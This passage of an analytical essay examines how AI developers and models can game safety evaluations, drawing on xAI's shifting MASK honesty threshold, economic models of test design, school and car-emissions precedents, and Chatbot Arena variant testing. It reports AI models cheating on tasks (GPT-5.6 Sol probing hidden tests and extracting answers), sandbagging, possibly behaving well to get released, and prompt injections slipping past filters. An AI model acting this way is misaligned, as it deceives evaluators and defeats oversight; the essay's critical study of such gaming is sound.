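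Whether the 8 percent limit is a mistake depends on what rate of harmful answers is tolerable, which the calculation can't show. If 5 percent was needlessly strict and a model at 6 percent is safe enough, then the looser limit corrects an error. Hidden retries can't be defended this way, because they make a model more likely to pass whatever the right limit is.

### When faking a good result costs something

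Besides shaping the test or picking among its results, the developer can change what goes into the test. Carmakers did this with defeat devices, software that cut a vehicle's emissions during tests. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) use that case to study how a regulator should design a test when the other side can secretly make its product look better than it is. Faking has drawbacks for the side doing it, which may include engineering work, fines and damage to reputation, and they grow with the size of the exaggeration.

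Suppose a safety score runs from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants to approve models whose true score is at least 70. Approval is worth $10 million to a developer, and each faked point costs $1 million. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 70, a developer whose model has a true score between 60 and 70 can profit by faking the missing points.

The regulator can solve this by setting the pass mark higher than it really needs, in this case at 80. The developer of a model at 69 would have to spend $11 million to win an approval worth $10 million, so it doesn't try. The developer of a model at 75 spends $5 million on faking and passes, which is the right outcome because the model was already good enough. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and show that the best test has to rely on it. The regulator gets every decision right, but developers of good models like this one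 have to pay to fake their scores.

This stops working when faking is cheap. At $200,000 a point, the pass mark would have to be 120, but the scale stops at 100. The regulator's best option is to set the mark at 100 and give some unsafe models a chance of approval so that they don't fake. For example, a model at 60 could spend $8 million to fake 40 points and gain $2 million overall, so the regulator has to offer it a 20 percent chance of approval without faking, which is worth the same. If true scores are spread evenly over the scale, and the regulator gains or loses in proportion to a model's distance from 70, then at $100,000 a point the regulator also has to reject some good models and approves only 60 percent of them. If faking is free, the regulator learns nothing from the test.

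Regulators are unlikely to run such a lottery, but the arithmetic shows how quickly a test loses value as faking a pass gets cheaper. AI tests may well be cheap to fake. Training a model on close copies of the test questions probably costs little compared with the revenue from a major release, unless the developer has a good chance of being caught and penalized.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how hard it is to fake a result and that a single number captures the property being tested. Neither assumption is realistic for AI. Perez-Richet and Skreta describe related work in which only the test-taker knows how well it can game the test, so a high score may come from either a good product or skill at gaming. Their test designer also shares the regulator's goals, but a developer that helps write the criterion has no reason to propose a pass mark ten points above what is needed.

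Being able to detect faking helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 models are safe. If the regulator has an accurate pass/fail test and can see how many unsafe models developers disguise as safe ones, developers will disguise exactly 30, provided faking is worthwhile at all. The regulator works out that a passing model is 50 percent likely to be safe, and approves it. Although the regulator wrote the test, faking makes it equivalent to the one the developer would have designed.

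The regulator can do better by adding a third grade between pass and fail. Suppose that, without any faking, 20 safe models get a clear pass, 10 safe and 10 unsafe models get a borderline grade, and 60 unsafe models fail. The regulator approves the clear passes and the borderline cases, 40 models in all, of which 10 are unsafe. If developers now disguise 30 unsafe models as safe, 20 of those get a clear pass, but the borderline group then contains too many unsafe models for the regulator to approve it. The regulator still approves 40 models, so the developers gain nothing, even if faking required no resources. The regulator can do better still with a finer set of grades. In this simplified setting, with only safe and unsafe models, the best test always keeps at least half the value of full information.

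All of this is necessary only because the regulator can't credibly threaten to reject every model whose developer faked results. If it could, a simple test would be enough.

### Who decides when there is enough evidence

A developer that decides when to stop testing can get the same advantage without faking anything or having a say in the test's content. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and reports everything it finds. The results come in gradually and make everyone more or less confident in the product. The company can continue, give up, or ask for approval.

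If the company can ask for approval only once, and the regulator has to decide on the evidence so far, the company stops testing as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve. With the same 100 models and free research, the regulator's belief that a model is safe starts at 30 percent and ends at either 50 percent or zero. Honest evidence can't shift belief in a predictable direction, so the average has to stay at 30 percent. That means 60 models reach 50 percent and get approved, and half of those are unsafe. This is the same result as Kamenica and Gentzkow's, but here all the data is honest and public.

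If research costs money, companies give up before their belief that a model is safe falls to zero. If they stop at 10 percent, only 50 models get approved, 25 of them safe, and companies abandon 5 safe models and 45 unsafe ones.

American drug law gave the regulator more control over time. Under a 1938 act, the Food and Drug Administration could ask for more evidence, and after 1962 it could set standards before research began. In the model, a regulator that can keep asking for evidence demands more than the bare minimum, but companies then give up sooner. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance therefore sets a somewhat lower one to keep research going. Both sides are better off than when the regulator decides during the research. If research is free and delay does no harm, a standard set in advance removes both kinds of error.

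But if research is expensive or delay is costly, Henry and Ottaviani find that society can be better off leaving authority with the company. The regulator doesn't pay for the research or share in the company's gains from approval, so it asks for too much evidence, and companies drop good products. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting developers control the process, and it deserves some weight when a test is a months-long study with human participants. It is much weaker when the test is a set of 200 prompts, which costs very little to run.

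The argument also depends on how the model measures benefit to society, which is the company's profit plus the regulator's gains and losses. If an AI system could harm many people whose losses the regulator doesn't fully count, this sum will favor the company too much. Even when the company has authority in the model, the regulator can still refuse, whereas most AI developers face no such veto before release.

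Other assumptions fit drugs better than AI. One is that nobody has private information at the start. Another is that the results are public, or at least that the regulator can verify them and knows how long the research lasted, whereas an AI developer can run tests that no outsider knows about. A third is that approval is permanent, but a company can withdraw or change an AI model that it hosts itself. The last is that the company earns the same from a harmful product as from a safe one, which leaves out lawsuits and loss of reputation. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) later examined withdrawal and liability, which could reduce the harm to the public from a mistaken pass and increase the developer's losses.

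### Private knowledge and repeated dealings

Both the persuasion model and the drug approval model assume that the company initially knows no more than the regulator. This may be the most important way AI differs from them. If a developer has already tried its AI model on five possible tests and then proposes the one with the best result, the calculation is the same as for five retries. Taking Grok 4's pass on MASK at face value means ignoring what xAI could already have known.

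An assessor who can see all five tests can ask why the developer didn't choose the hardest, and treat a poor explanation as evidence against the model. How soon a firm applies for approval may also reveal something about its product. But an assessor who sees only the chosen test can't draw either inference with much confidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this gap in knowledge as the core problem of AI regulation and builds on research into statistical testing that accounts for the incentives of the party being tested.

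Developers' private knowledge of their models can also change the odds that a model is safe before it takes the test. A developer that knows its model has a 34 percent chance of passing by luck still gains by applying if approval is worth more than about three times the cost of the test. An easier test therefore attracts more unsafe models. Both terms in Bayes' rule get worse, because a smaller share of the models that apply are safe and a larger share of the unsafe ones pass.

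Developers and assessors also deal with each other repeatedly. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models repeated evaluation of an AI agent that benefits from future deployment. If the scores don't affect deployment, the agent has no incentive to distort them. The more the evaluator relies on the scores, and the more future deployment is worth, the more the agent sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability). This result is a mathematical form of Campbell's law. A developer seeking permission for one model after another would have a similar incentive to distort scores.

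Reputation can also discourage gaming when a developer will be tested again, because if it gets caught, people may not believe its next pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention reputation as one way that people hold themselves to honest reporting. But it works only if undeserved passes are discovered, and a model that would help someone build a weapon may be on the market for years before anyone tries to use it that way.

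*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how open to make its system to checks and how much to spend on reducing harm. Buyers insist on a minimum level of openness, and a regulator can impose penalties if someone finds evidence of harm. In the model, the vendor always provides exactly the minimum openness, because more would cost money and make the vendor easier to catch. In the paper's illustrative example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37 percent when customers find it hard to switch vendors and there are no independent audits, to 27 percent when switching is easier, and to zero when there are independent audits as well.

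In all three cases the vendor meets the same visible minimum. Someone who knows only that a vendor met it can't tell whether the chance of harm is 37 percent or zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1. In the model, the vendor has no influence over the minimum. A developer that helps set it would benefit from a lower one, because it would spend less on meeting the requirement and leave less evidence for anyone to find.

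## Choosing the measure and placing the threshold

A developer can make a pass almost certain by getting an easy enough criterion adopted before testing begins, without faking results or hiding failed attempts.

### How a criterion becomes easy

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model won't resist human control. Nobody can score that directly, so the developer scores something else, such as how often the model flatters its users. What a good score is worth depends on how closely flattery and resistance to control go together across models. Statisticians express this as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect one. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a model in the better half on the measure has this chance of also being in the better half on the property:

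½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The chance is 86 percent when r = 0.9 but only 56 percent, little better than a coin toss, when r = 0.2. A stricter threshold helps little when the measure is weak. If the developer's model had to score in the top tenth of models on the measure instead of the top half, the chance at r = 0.2 would rise only to 64 percent.

Even with a good measure, a pass adds no information beyond the score if the developer already knew that its model met the threshold. The threshold could still stop a worse model later, so it matters how the developer responds to such a model.

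Some criteria compare the model with a baseline instead of a fixed number. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards if its model greatly increases the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory task. Suppose 30 percent succeed with the model and 10 percent with an ordinary search engine, a difference of 20 points. If the developer lets the comparison group use last year's AI model and 25 percent succeed, the difference shrinks to 5 points, although the new model is just as dangerous. Either comparison can be reasonable, but a developer that sees both results before choosing the baseline can pick the one that avoids the extra safeguards.

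Finally, the developer can define the threshold in words that no result contradicts, such as "severe", "meaningful" or "acceptable", as many company frameworks do. One check is to ask, before the test, for an example of a result that would count as a failure. If nobody can give one, the developer can describe any score as acceptable. A threshold in words can still be reasonable, because some risks don't reduce to one score, and a written judgement with reasons at least gives an outsider something to dispute.

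### What MASK measures

xAI's honesty limit is a good case for studying these choices because the company published both a number and a series of scores. The limit used MASK, the set of 1,000 questions on which Grok 4 narrowly passed.

MASK tests a model on the same fact in separate conversations. One includes instructions that give the model a reason to lie, and another uses a neutral question to elicit its belief. xAI counts a lie when the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no to the neutral question, it has lied.

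A model that lies on 49 percent of the questions may not be honest on the other 51 percent, because evasive answers and answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied on 63 percent of MASK questions and was honest on only 14 percent. So a model could get under the limit by evading more questions, without answering any more of them honestly.

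In its August 2025 framework, xAI used the MASK limit as its acceptance criterion for loss of control, the risk that people will no longer be able to direct or stop a model. That risk is much broader than the lying that MASK tests. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely, but acknowledged that such scenarios are hard to specify.

Critics replied that MASK reveals very little about catastrophic risk. It mostly tests whether a model puts its instructions ahead of the truth, which is different from whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with hidden goals might detect the test and behave well, and an honest model can still have the wrong goals. The critics also thought the 50 percent threshold was far too high even if the measure were relevant.

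They seem right about the most serious cases, because a good MASK score can't rule out that a model is behaving well in order to get released. A bad score is more useful. People who supervise a model have to rely on what it tells them, so a model that lies whenever its instructions favor lying is harder to supervise. MASK would therefore be a reasonable warning sign but a poor basis for accepting the risk of losing control.

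### Twelve months of honesty scores

xAI published the following results between August 2025 and August 2026. Lower scores are better.

| Date of card | Model | Measure | Dishonesty rate | Published limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Below 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 47% | Below 50% |
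| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 63% | Below 50% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, thinking | MASK | 49% | Below 50% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, non-thinking | MASK | 46% | Below 50% |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | Modified MASK | 27% | Below 50% on MASK |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

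xAI gave no reason for choosing one half. Grok 4 was already on the market, so a limit of 40 percent would have put it in breach. xAI also didn't publish the model's rate without the honesty instruction in its system prompt.

Six days later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, even though it lied on 71.9 percent of the questions, above the 50 percent limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says the result was not a serious concern because xAI didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It suggests that the model lied because safety training had taught it to answer every query that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. The card does not mention the limit, and the framework contained no exception for coding models.

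xAI's explanation has some merit, because pretending that a zoo has mammoths is very different from fixing a bug. But xAI also noted that people could use the model for ordinary chat, and honesty matters in coding too, because a programmer needs to know whether an assistant really made the changes it reports. xAI later built a benchmark for this, FalseClaimBench, which compares what a coding agent says it did with the actual state of the files (*Grok 4.5 Model Card*, 2026). That would have been a better measure for Grok Code Fast 1 than MASK. However, xAI released the model while MASK was still in its framework, even though the model failed it.

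The September result was mixed. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 47 percent of the questions when it reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it didn't. Adding a short instruction to be truthful reduced these figures to 21 and 54 percent, so the non-reasoning mode was above the limit either way. xAI left the instruction out of the prompt it deployed and recommended that developers add it. The framework didn't say whether each mode had to pass, so xAI could perhaps have argued that one passing mode was enough, although the card doesn't make that argument.

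Grok 4.1 passed in both modes, at 49 and 46 percent. xAI reported that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying, yet both rates were higher than Grok 4's. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a rate near one half is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scores 49 percent could easily have a true rate of 50 or 51 and still clearly pass under a criterion with no safety margin.

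On 30 December 2025, xAI issued a new version of the framework, written to comply with California's SB 53. It kept the MASK limit and repeated a sentence from August about plans to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but it added none. By then, xAI had released one model, and one mode of another model, that exceeded the limit. The new version didn't mention either.

### A new way to grade the test

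In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27 percent on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the changes. The table lists 43 percent for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published for the original test. xAI concluded that the new model was significantly more honest, possibly because it followed instructions better. That may be true, but if the 43 percent came from the original test, the changes to the test could explain some or all of the difference. xAI gave no result for the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 because MASK's instructions interfered with those given to the individual agents.

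xAI dropped the limit in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The new framework doesn't mention MASK and gives no numerical threshold for any test, so the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries is gone too. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", after reviewing risk tiers, which the public text doesn't define, and adding "appropriate safety margins". It bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. The document uses the vocabulary of the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to set measurable tiers and send the AI Office an unredacted framework, so an unpublished version with numbers may exist.

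Two weeks later, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 lied on 0.67 percent of MASK-Rectified. According to xAI, the new grading no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly role-playing rather than stating a real belief. The company described the result as a release indicator, not a pass/fail result.

The stated reason is a good one, because a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may be acting a part the user asked for. Critics had made much the same objection to MASK in 2025. But MASK often creates pressure by giving the model a role, so the correction can remove a large share of the lies. Deciding which role-play is obvious also takes judgement, and xAI doesn't report in the card how its grader made that decision or how often humans agreed with it.

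The old and new scores are therefore not comparable. Suppose a model lies on 450 of 1,000 questions under the old grading, and the new grading reclassifies 440 of those answers as role-play. Its dishonesty rate falls from 45 to 1 percent while its behavior stays the same. The drop from 49 percent for Grok 4.1 to 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 may reflect both this effect and a real improvement. Nobody outside xAI can separate the two, because the company hasn't published both gradings for any one model. The size of the new test is also unclear. On 1,000 questions, 0.67 percent would be 6.7 lies, so xAI must have used a different number of questions or averaged several runs. The rates for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are comparable because xAI reports both on MASK-Rectified, and Grok 4.6 was somewhat less honest by that measure, at 1.90 percent.

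The documents don't show why xAI dropped the limit or changed the grading. A company worried about failing would have a motive to do both, especially after SB 53 made it risky to break a published framework. But a score of 0.67 percent would have easily passed the old 50 percent limit, so xAI could have kept that limit and claimed a huge margin. Similarly, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 and 96.7 percent of dangerous biology and chemistry queries on xAI's internal tests, which would have met a 1-in-20 limit if the queries were similar to the restricted set. The record fits evasion, but it fits equally well with the possibility that xAI decided MASK had always been a bad criterion and stopped using it as one.

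The limit's replacement is harder to defend, because nobody can check it. xAI describes Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without stating a threshold. The model got 65.5 percent on the virology test, about three times the 22.1 percent that xAI had given as the average for human experts. Grok 4.6 then got 67.4 percent, and xAI wrote that it was below the safety thresholds in the June framework, which contains no number to compare with either score. A threshold might well be above expert performance, since answering questions is not the same as building a weapon. But readers who don't know the threshold can't tell whether the next model has crossed it.

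### When states chose what counts as proficient

American schools provide many more examples of thresholds written by the parties that had to meet them. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and aim to make all of them "proficient" by 2014. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced sanctions if they kept missing their yearly targets. But each state chose its own test and cut score, the lowest mark that counted as proficient. A state could reduce the number of failing schools by teaching children better or by setting an easier cut score.

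The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, compared states' cut scores using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Samples of pupils in every state take this test, which the states don't write and which carries no penalty for schools. If 70 percent of fourth-graders in a state's sampled schools passed the state test, NCES would find the NAEP score that 70 percent of pupils in those schools reached or exceeded. That was roughly where the state's cut score lay on the NAEP scale. With an easier state standard, more pupils would have passed and the matching NAEP score would have been lower.

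NCES mapped the 2009 results and found that 35 of 50 states had set their standard for proficient fourth-grade reading below 208, the mark for "Basic" on NAEP, the national test. In those states, a child could be rated proficient while reading below the Basic level. The strictest and most lenient states were more than 60 points apart, about twice the distance between NAEP's marks for Basic and "Proficient" (238). In fourth-grade mathematics, only 7 of 50 states set their standard below Basic.

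An earlier NCES comparison found that between 2005 and 2007, fifteen states made at least one of their standards easier and eight made standards stricter. These changes are closer to evidence of gaming than a single year's figures, because a state that has always had a low standard may just have a different idea of proficiency. But the sanctions are only one possible reason for the changes. States also replaced tests and revised what they taught, and some made standards stricter under the same federal law.

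The mapping also compares only how hard the standards are to meet, not whether states test the right things. State tests and NAEP differ in content, and children may try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't count. NAEP's Proficient level is demanding, and NCES warns that it doesn't mean performing at grade level. A state standard below Proficient may therefore be sensible, though one far below Basic is harder to justify. The differences between states narrowed over the following decade as many of them adopted new tests and more similar standards.

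The common scale is the useful part of this design for AI. NCES had a second measurement of the same children that the states didn't control, so it didn't have to discover anyone's motives or accept any state's account of its own test. Copying the method directly would be hard, because a state has thousands of pupils and an AI company has a handful of models. But an outside tester could still run several companies' models on one test that none of the companies chose, and see whether models with very different abilities all count as below their developers' thresholds.

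### When carmakers supplied the baseline

EU law limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The EU planned to define the 2025 target as a 15 percent cut from the 2021 level, so carmakers could make that target easier to meet by reporting higher emissions in 2021. The 2021 level had to come from a new laboratory test, the WLTP, which was replacing an older, less realistic one.

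Under the new procedure, a carmaker tested a vehicle and then declared an official value, which could be higher than the measured one but not lower. Companies normally have reason to declare a low value, since high emissions can mean fines for them and higher taxes for their customers. But during the changeover, compliance with the EU limits still depended on results converted to the old test, so a high WLTP value did the company much less harm and could raise the baseline for years to come.

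In July 2018, the European Commission reported that declared WLTP values were on average 4.5 percent higher than measured values, and in some cases up to 13 percent higher. It also found signs that companies were inflating the measured values, for example by starting a test with a depleted battery or switching off the function that stops the engine when a car is stationary.

The effect on the target is easy to calculate. If a baseline is inflated by a fraction i, and the rule requires a cut of c, the real cut is

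1 − (1 + i) × (1 − c)

Suppose a company's cars emit 100 grams per kilometre, and the law requires a 15 percent cut from the value the company declares. If it declares 100 grams, its target is 85 grams. If it declares 104.5 grams, its target is 88.8 grams and the real cut is only 11.2 percent. If it declares 113 grams, its target is about 96 grams and the real cut is 4 percent.

The Commission responded by removing the declared value from the baseline. In December 2018, it adopted rules that made carmakers report measured values as well as declared ones, and the EU used measured emissions to calculate the 2021 starting point. The Commission also tightened the test procedures, because carmakers could still raise the measured value by testing a car with an empty battery.

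These findings don't prove that the industry had a plan, because they came from the first vehicles to go through the new procedure and an average doesn't show which companies were responsible. A carmaker may also declare a slightly high value so that normal variation in the factory doesn't push some cars over the official figure. That could explain a small gap, but it is a poor explanation for a gap of 13 percent or for the empty batteries. The Commission was fortunate to find the problem before the baseline year, and because the measured values already existed, it could use them in place of the declared ones. A regulator that had received only the declared values would have had nothing to compare them with.

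### Signs of a lenient threshold

An outsider usually can't see how a developer chose its threshold. The most informative evidence is a chain of reasoning from harm to the number. A developer might start with the greatest risk it is prepared to accept, estimate how often people will try to misuse the model, and work out what refusal rate would keep the risk below that level. Any of these steps may be wrong, but others can dispute them, which they can't do with a bare figure such as "less than 1 out of 2". A good way to check for such reasoning is to ask what would happen at half or twice the threshold. If the developer can't say what extra harm a looser limit would allow, the number probably didn't come from an estimate of harm.

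Checking which models would fail also helps. If older models, rival models and a model deliberately trained to behave badly would all pass, the threshold is lenient or the measure is poor. xAI's 50 percent limit is better in this respect than its reputation suggests, because it separates some models from others. Grok 2 would have failed it, and Grok Code Fast 1 did fail it, though xAI didn't act on the result.

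A developer's response to a failure is therefore better evidence of whether the threshold matters than the number itself. A developer that delays a release, fixes the model or openly admits to breaking its own rule shows that the threshold can change a decision, while one that releases the model and explains why the score doesn't matter shows that it can't, even if the explanation is reasonable. Until a model fails, outsiders have to judge the threshold on weaker evidence.

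Timing is part of that weaker evidence. A threshold that first appears after the scores, and that the model narrowly passes, should raise suspicion, and a pattern of narrow passes should raise more. But a developer can set a sound threshold late, and a careful developer will check existing scores to avoid setting one that is impossible to meet. The date matters much less if the company can show that it derived the threshold independently of its own model's score.

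A relative criterion should be checked mainly for who gains from a high or low baseline. Carmakers normally benefit from low emissions figures, but they benefited from high ones in the year that set the target. An AI developer can face a similar reversal. It has reason to report strong results for last year's model when selling it, but if a rule later judges the new model by how much more dangerous it is than the old one, a high score for the old model's dangerous abilities makes the new one look safer. Raw results and test settings are more useful than the summary figure for checking this, as they were for the Commission.

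A developer that changes a measure should report scores on both versions. xAI could have graded Grok 4.5 by the old MASK rules and Grok 4 by the new ones, which would have shown readers how much of the fall came from the grading. This takes little work, because the developer can often regrade saved answers. If a developer announces a large improvement together with a new measure and doesn't report scores on both versions, it makes sense to treat the new score as the start of a new series.

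## Setting the test conditions and scoring the results

In November 2025, xAI found a mistake in its refusal tests. The test set contains several thousand harmful requests in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, but a wrong setting had limited earlier evaluations to the English ones. xAI disclosed this in the model card for Grok 4.1 and warned that the model's answer rates of 7 and 5 percent were not comparable with older results, such as Grok 4's rate of at most 1 percent. The cards don't show how much of the increase comes from the added languages and how much from the new model.

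This was probably an honest mistake, since correcting it made xAI's newer model look worse. But a single setting determined whether the score covered six languages or one, and readers of the earlier cards couldn't have noticed. Even when the measure and threshold are fixed, whoever runs a test makes many choices like this, and some can change a fail into a pass.

### Elicitation, question format and attempts

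The Grok 4.1 card also shows how much results depend on how a tester words a request. xAI uses a filter to block requests for restricted biology and chemistry before they reach the model. The filter missed 3 percent of direct biology requests, but 20 percent of those with a prompt injection, which is text meant to trick the system into ignoring its rules. For chemistry, the rate rose from 0 to 12 percent. The filter alone would meet xAI's 1-in-20 limit on direct requests but far exceed it on those with injections, though the model may refuse some of the requests that get through.

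The format of the questions can matter just as much. OpenAI tested its o3 model on SecureBio's virology test in a format where the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59 percent. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology between the two models.

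Evaluators must also decide how many attempts to allow. If a model solves a task 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 percent. The better figure depends on how easily the user can check an answer. Someone who asks for code can see whether each attempt runs and so in effect gets all ten, but someone who follows a laboratory protocol may lose weeks on each wrong answer, so the single-attempt figure is closer to that person's experience. A developer could accurately report 20 percent in a dangerous-capability test and 89 percent in an advertisement for the same model.

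### Legal flexibility and illegal software in car tests

Many small, defensible choices can add up to a large error, as they did for years in European tests of carbon dioxide emissions. Under the NEDC, the laboratory test used before the WLTP, a carmaker could test a car at 20 to 30 °C with a fully charged battery, pick a light version within its weight class, and measure the car's air and rolling resistance itself on a track of its choice. It could then declare an emissions value up to 4 percent lower than the one it had measured.

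*From Laboratory to Road*, a report series by the research group International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. New cars emitted about 8 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39 percent more in 2017. Meanwhile, the official average for new cars fell by about 30 percent, from roughly 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adjusted for the gap between laboratory and road, the average fell by only 10 percent, from about 184 to 165 grams. Some of the gap has other causes, such as air conditioning, which stayed off during the test. But drivers' habits probably didn't change enough in 16 years to explain much of its growth.

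Volkswagen's software affected emissions of a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and it was illegal. It detected the laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On American roads, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide when the fraud came to light in 2015.

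It isn't always obvious whether a test condition is legal. Volkswagen replaced the illegal software with an update that the German regulator approved. The update reduced exhaust cleaning when the outside temperature was below 15 °C or above 33 °C, which Volkswagen said protected the engine. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was also a defeat device, and that engine protection could not justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

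The legal gap in carbon dioxide figures is the more useful precedent for AI evaluations. Investigators can search for code that detects a test, but no single NEDC allowance looked like misconduct. If ten test conditions each lower a score by 3 percent, together they lower it by 26 percent, and the tester can give a decent reason for each condition.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR ran into a different scoring problem in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks and records which ones it completes. It knows how long each task takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to about a day. It uses these times and the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

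GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, rather than solving the problem as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup, and reported three estimates from the same data.

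| What METR does with a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate would be well below that threshold under METR's standard rule but above it under the other two. The standard estimate put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

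None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, which makes the model look safer in a dangerous-capability test. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with software skills it may not have, although finding a way into a hidden test would be relevant in a test of hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

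METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also noted that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so anyone who recommends a test setup has some influence over the results, even with no say over the scoring.

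### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

METR published all three estimates. A developer that tests several versions of a model can choose to publish only the best score, and some did this on Chatbot Arena. On this website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions under false names, see the scores, and choose which version to release. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

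The researchers also tried the tactic themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is true, but the same random variation lets a company gain a few points by testing two equally good copies and publishing the better score.

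The two sides disagreed most about how large this gain is. If the scores of n variants follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best one will on average exceed the mean by

s × m(n)

where m(n) is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues describe their simulated result in two ways, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. These can't both come from the same distribution, because s would have to be about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a spread of about 5 points, close to what random variation in the votes would produce by itself.

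LMArena's figure is therefore believable for equally good variants, but the scores of variants that differ in style or training will have a wider spread. With s at 20 points, the best of 27 would gain about 40 points. Much of that gain would be real, because voters would prefer the chosen variant, and the real part would disappear only if the company released a different one. LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new votes come in, which is correct for the part that comes from luck.

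Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that any company could test as many variants as it had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI.

In the best-known case, the model Meta entered on LMArena was different from the one it released. Meta had tuned the entry, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that it gave longer answers with more formatting and emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena then added the released version, which came 32nd according to a social media post in Tech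 Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, noted that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If so, each score may have been accurate for the model tested, but no downloadable model achieved all of them.

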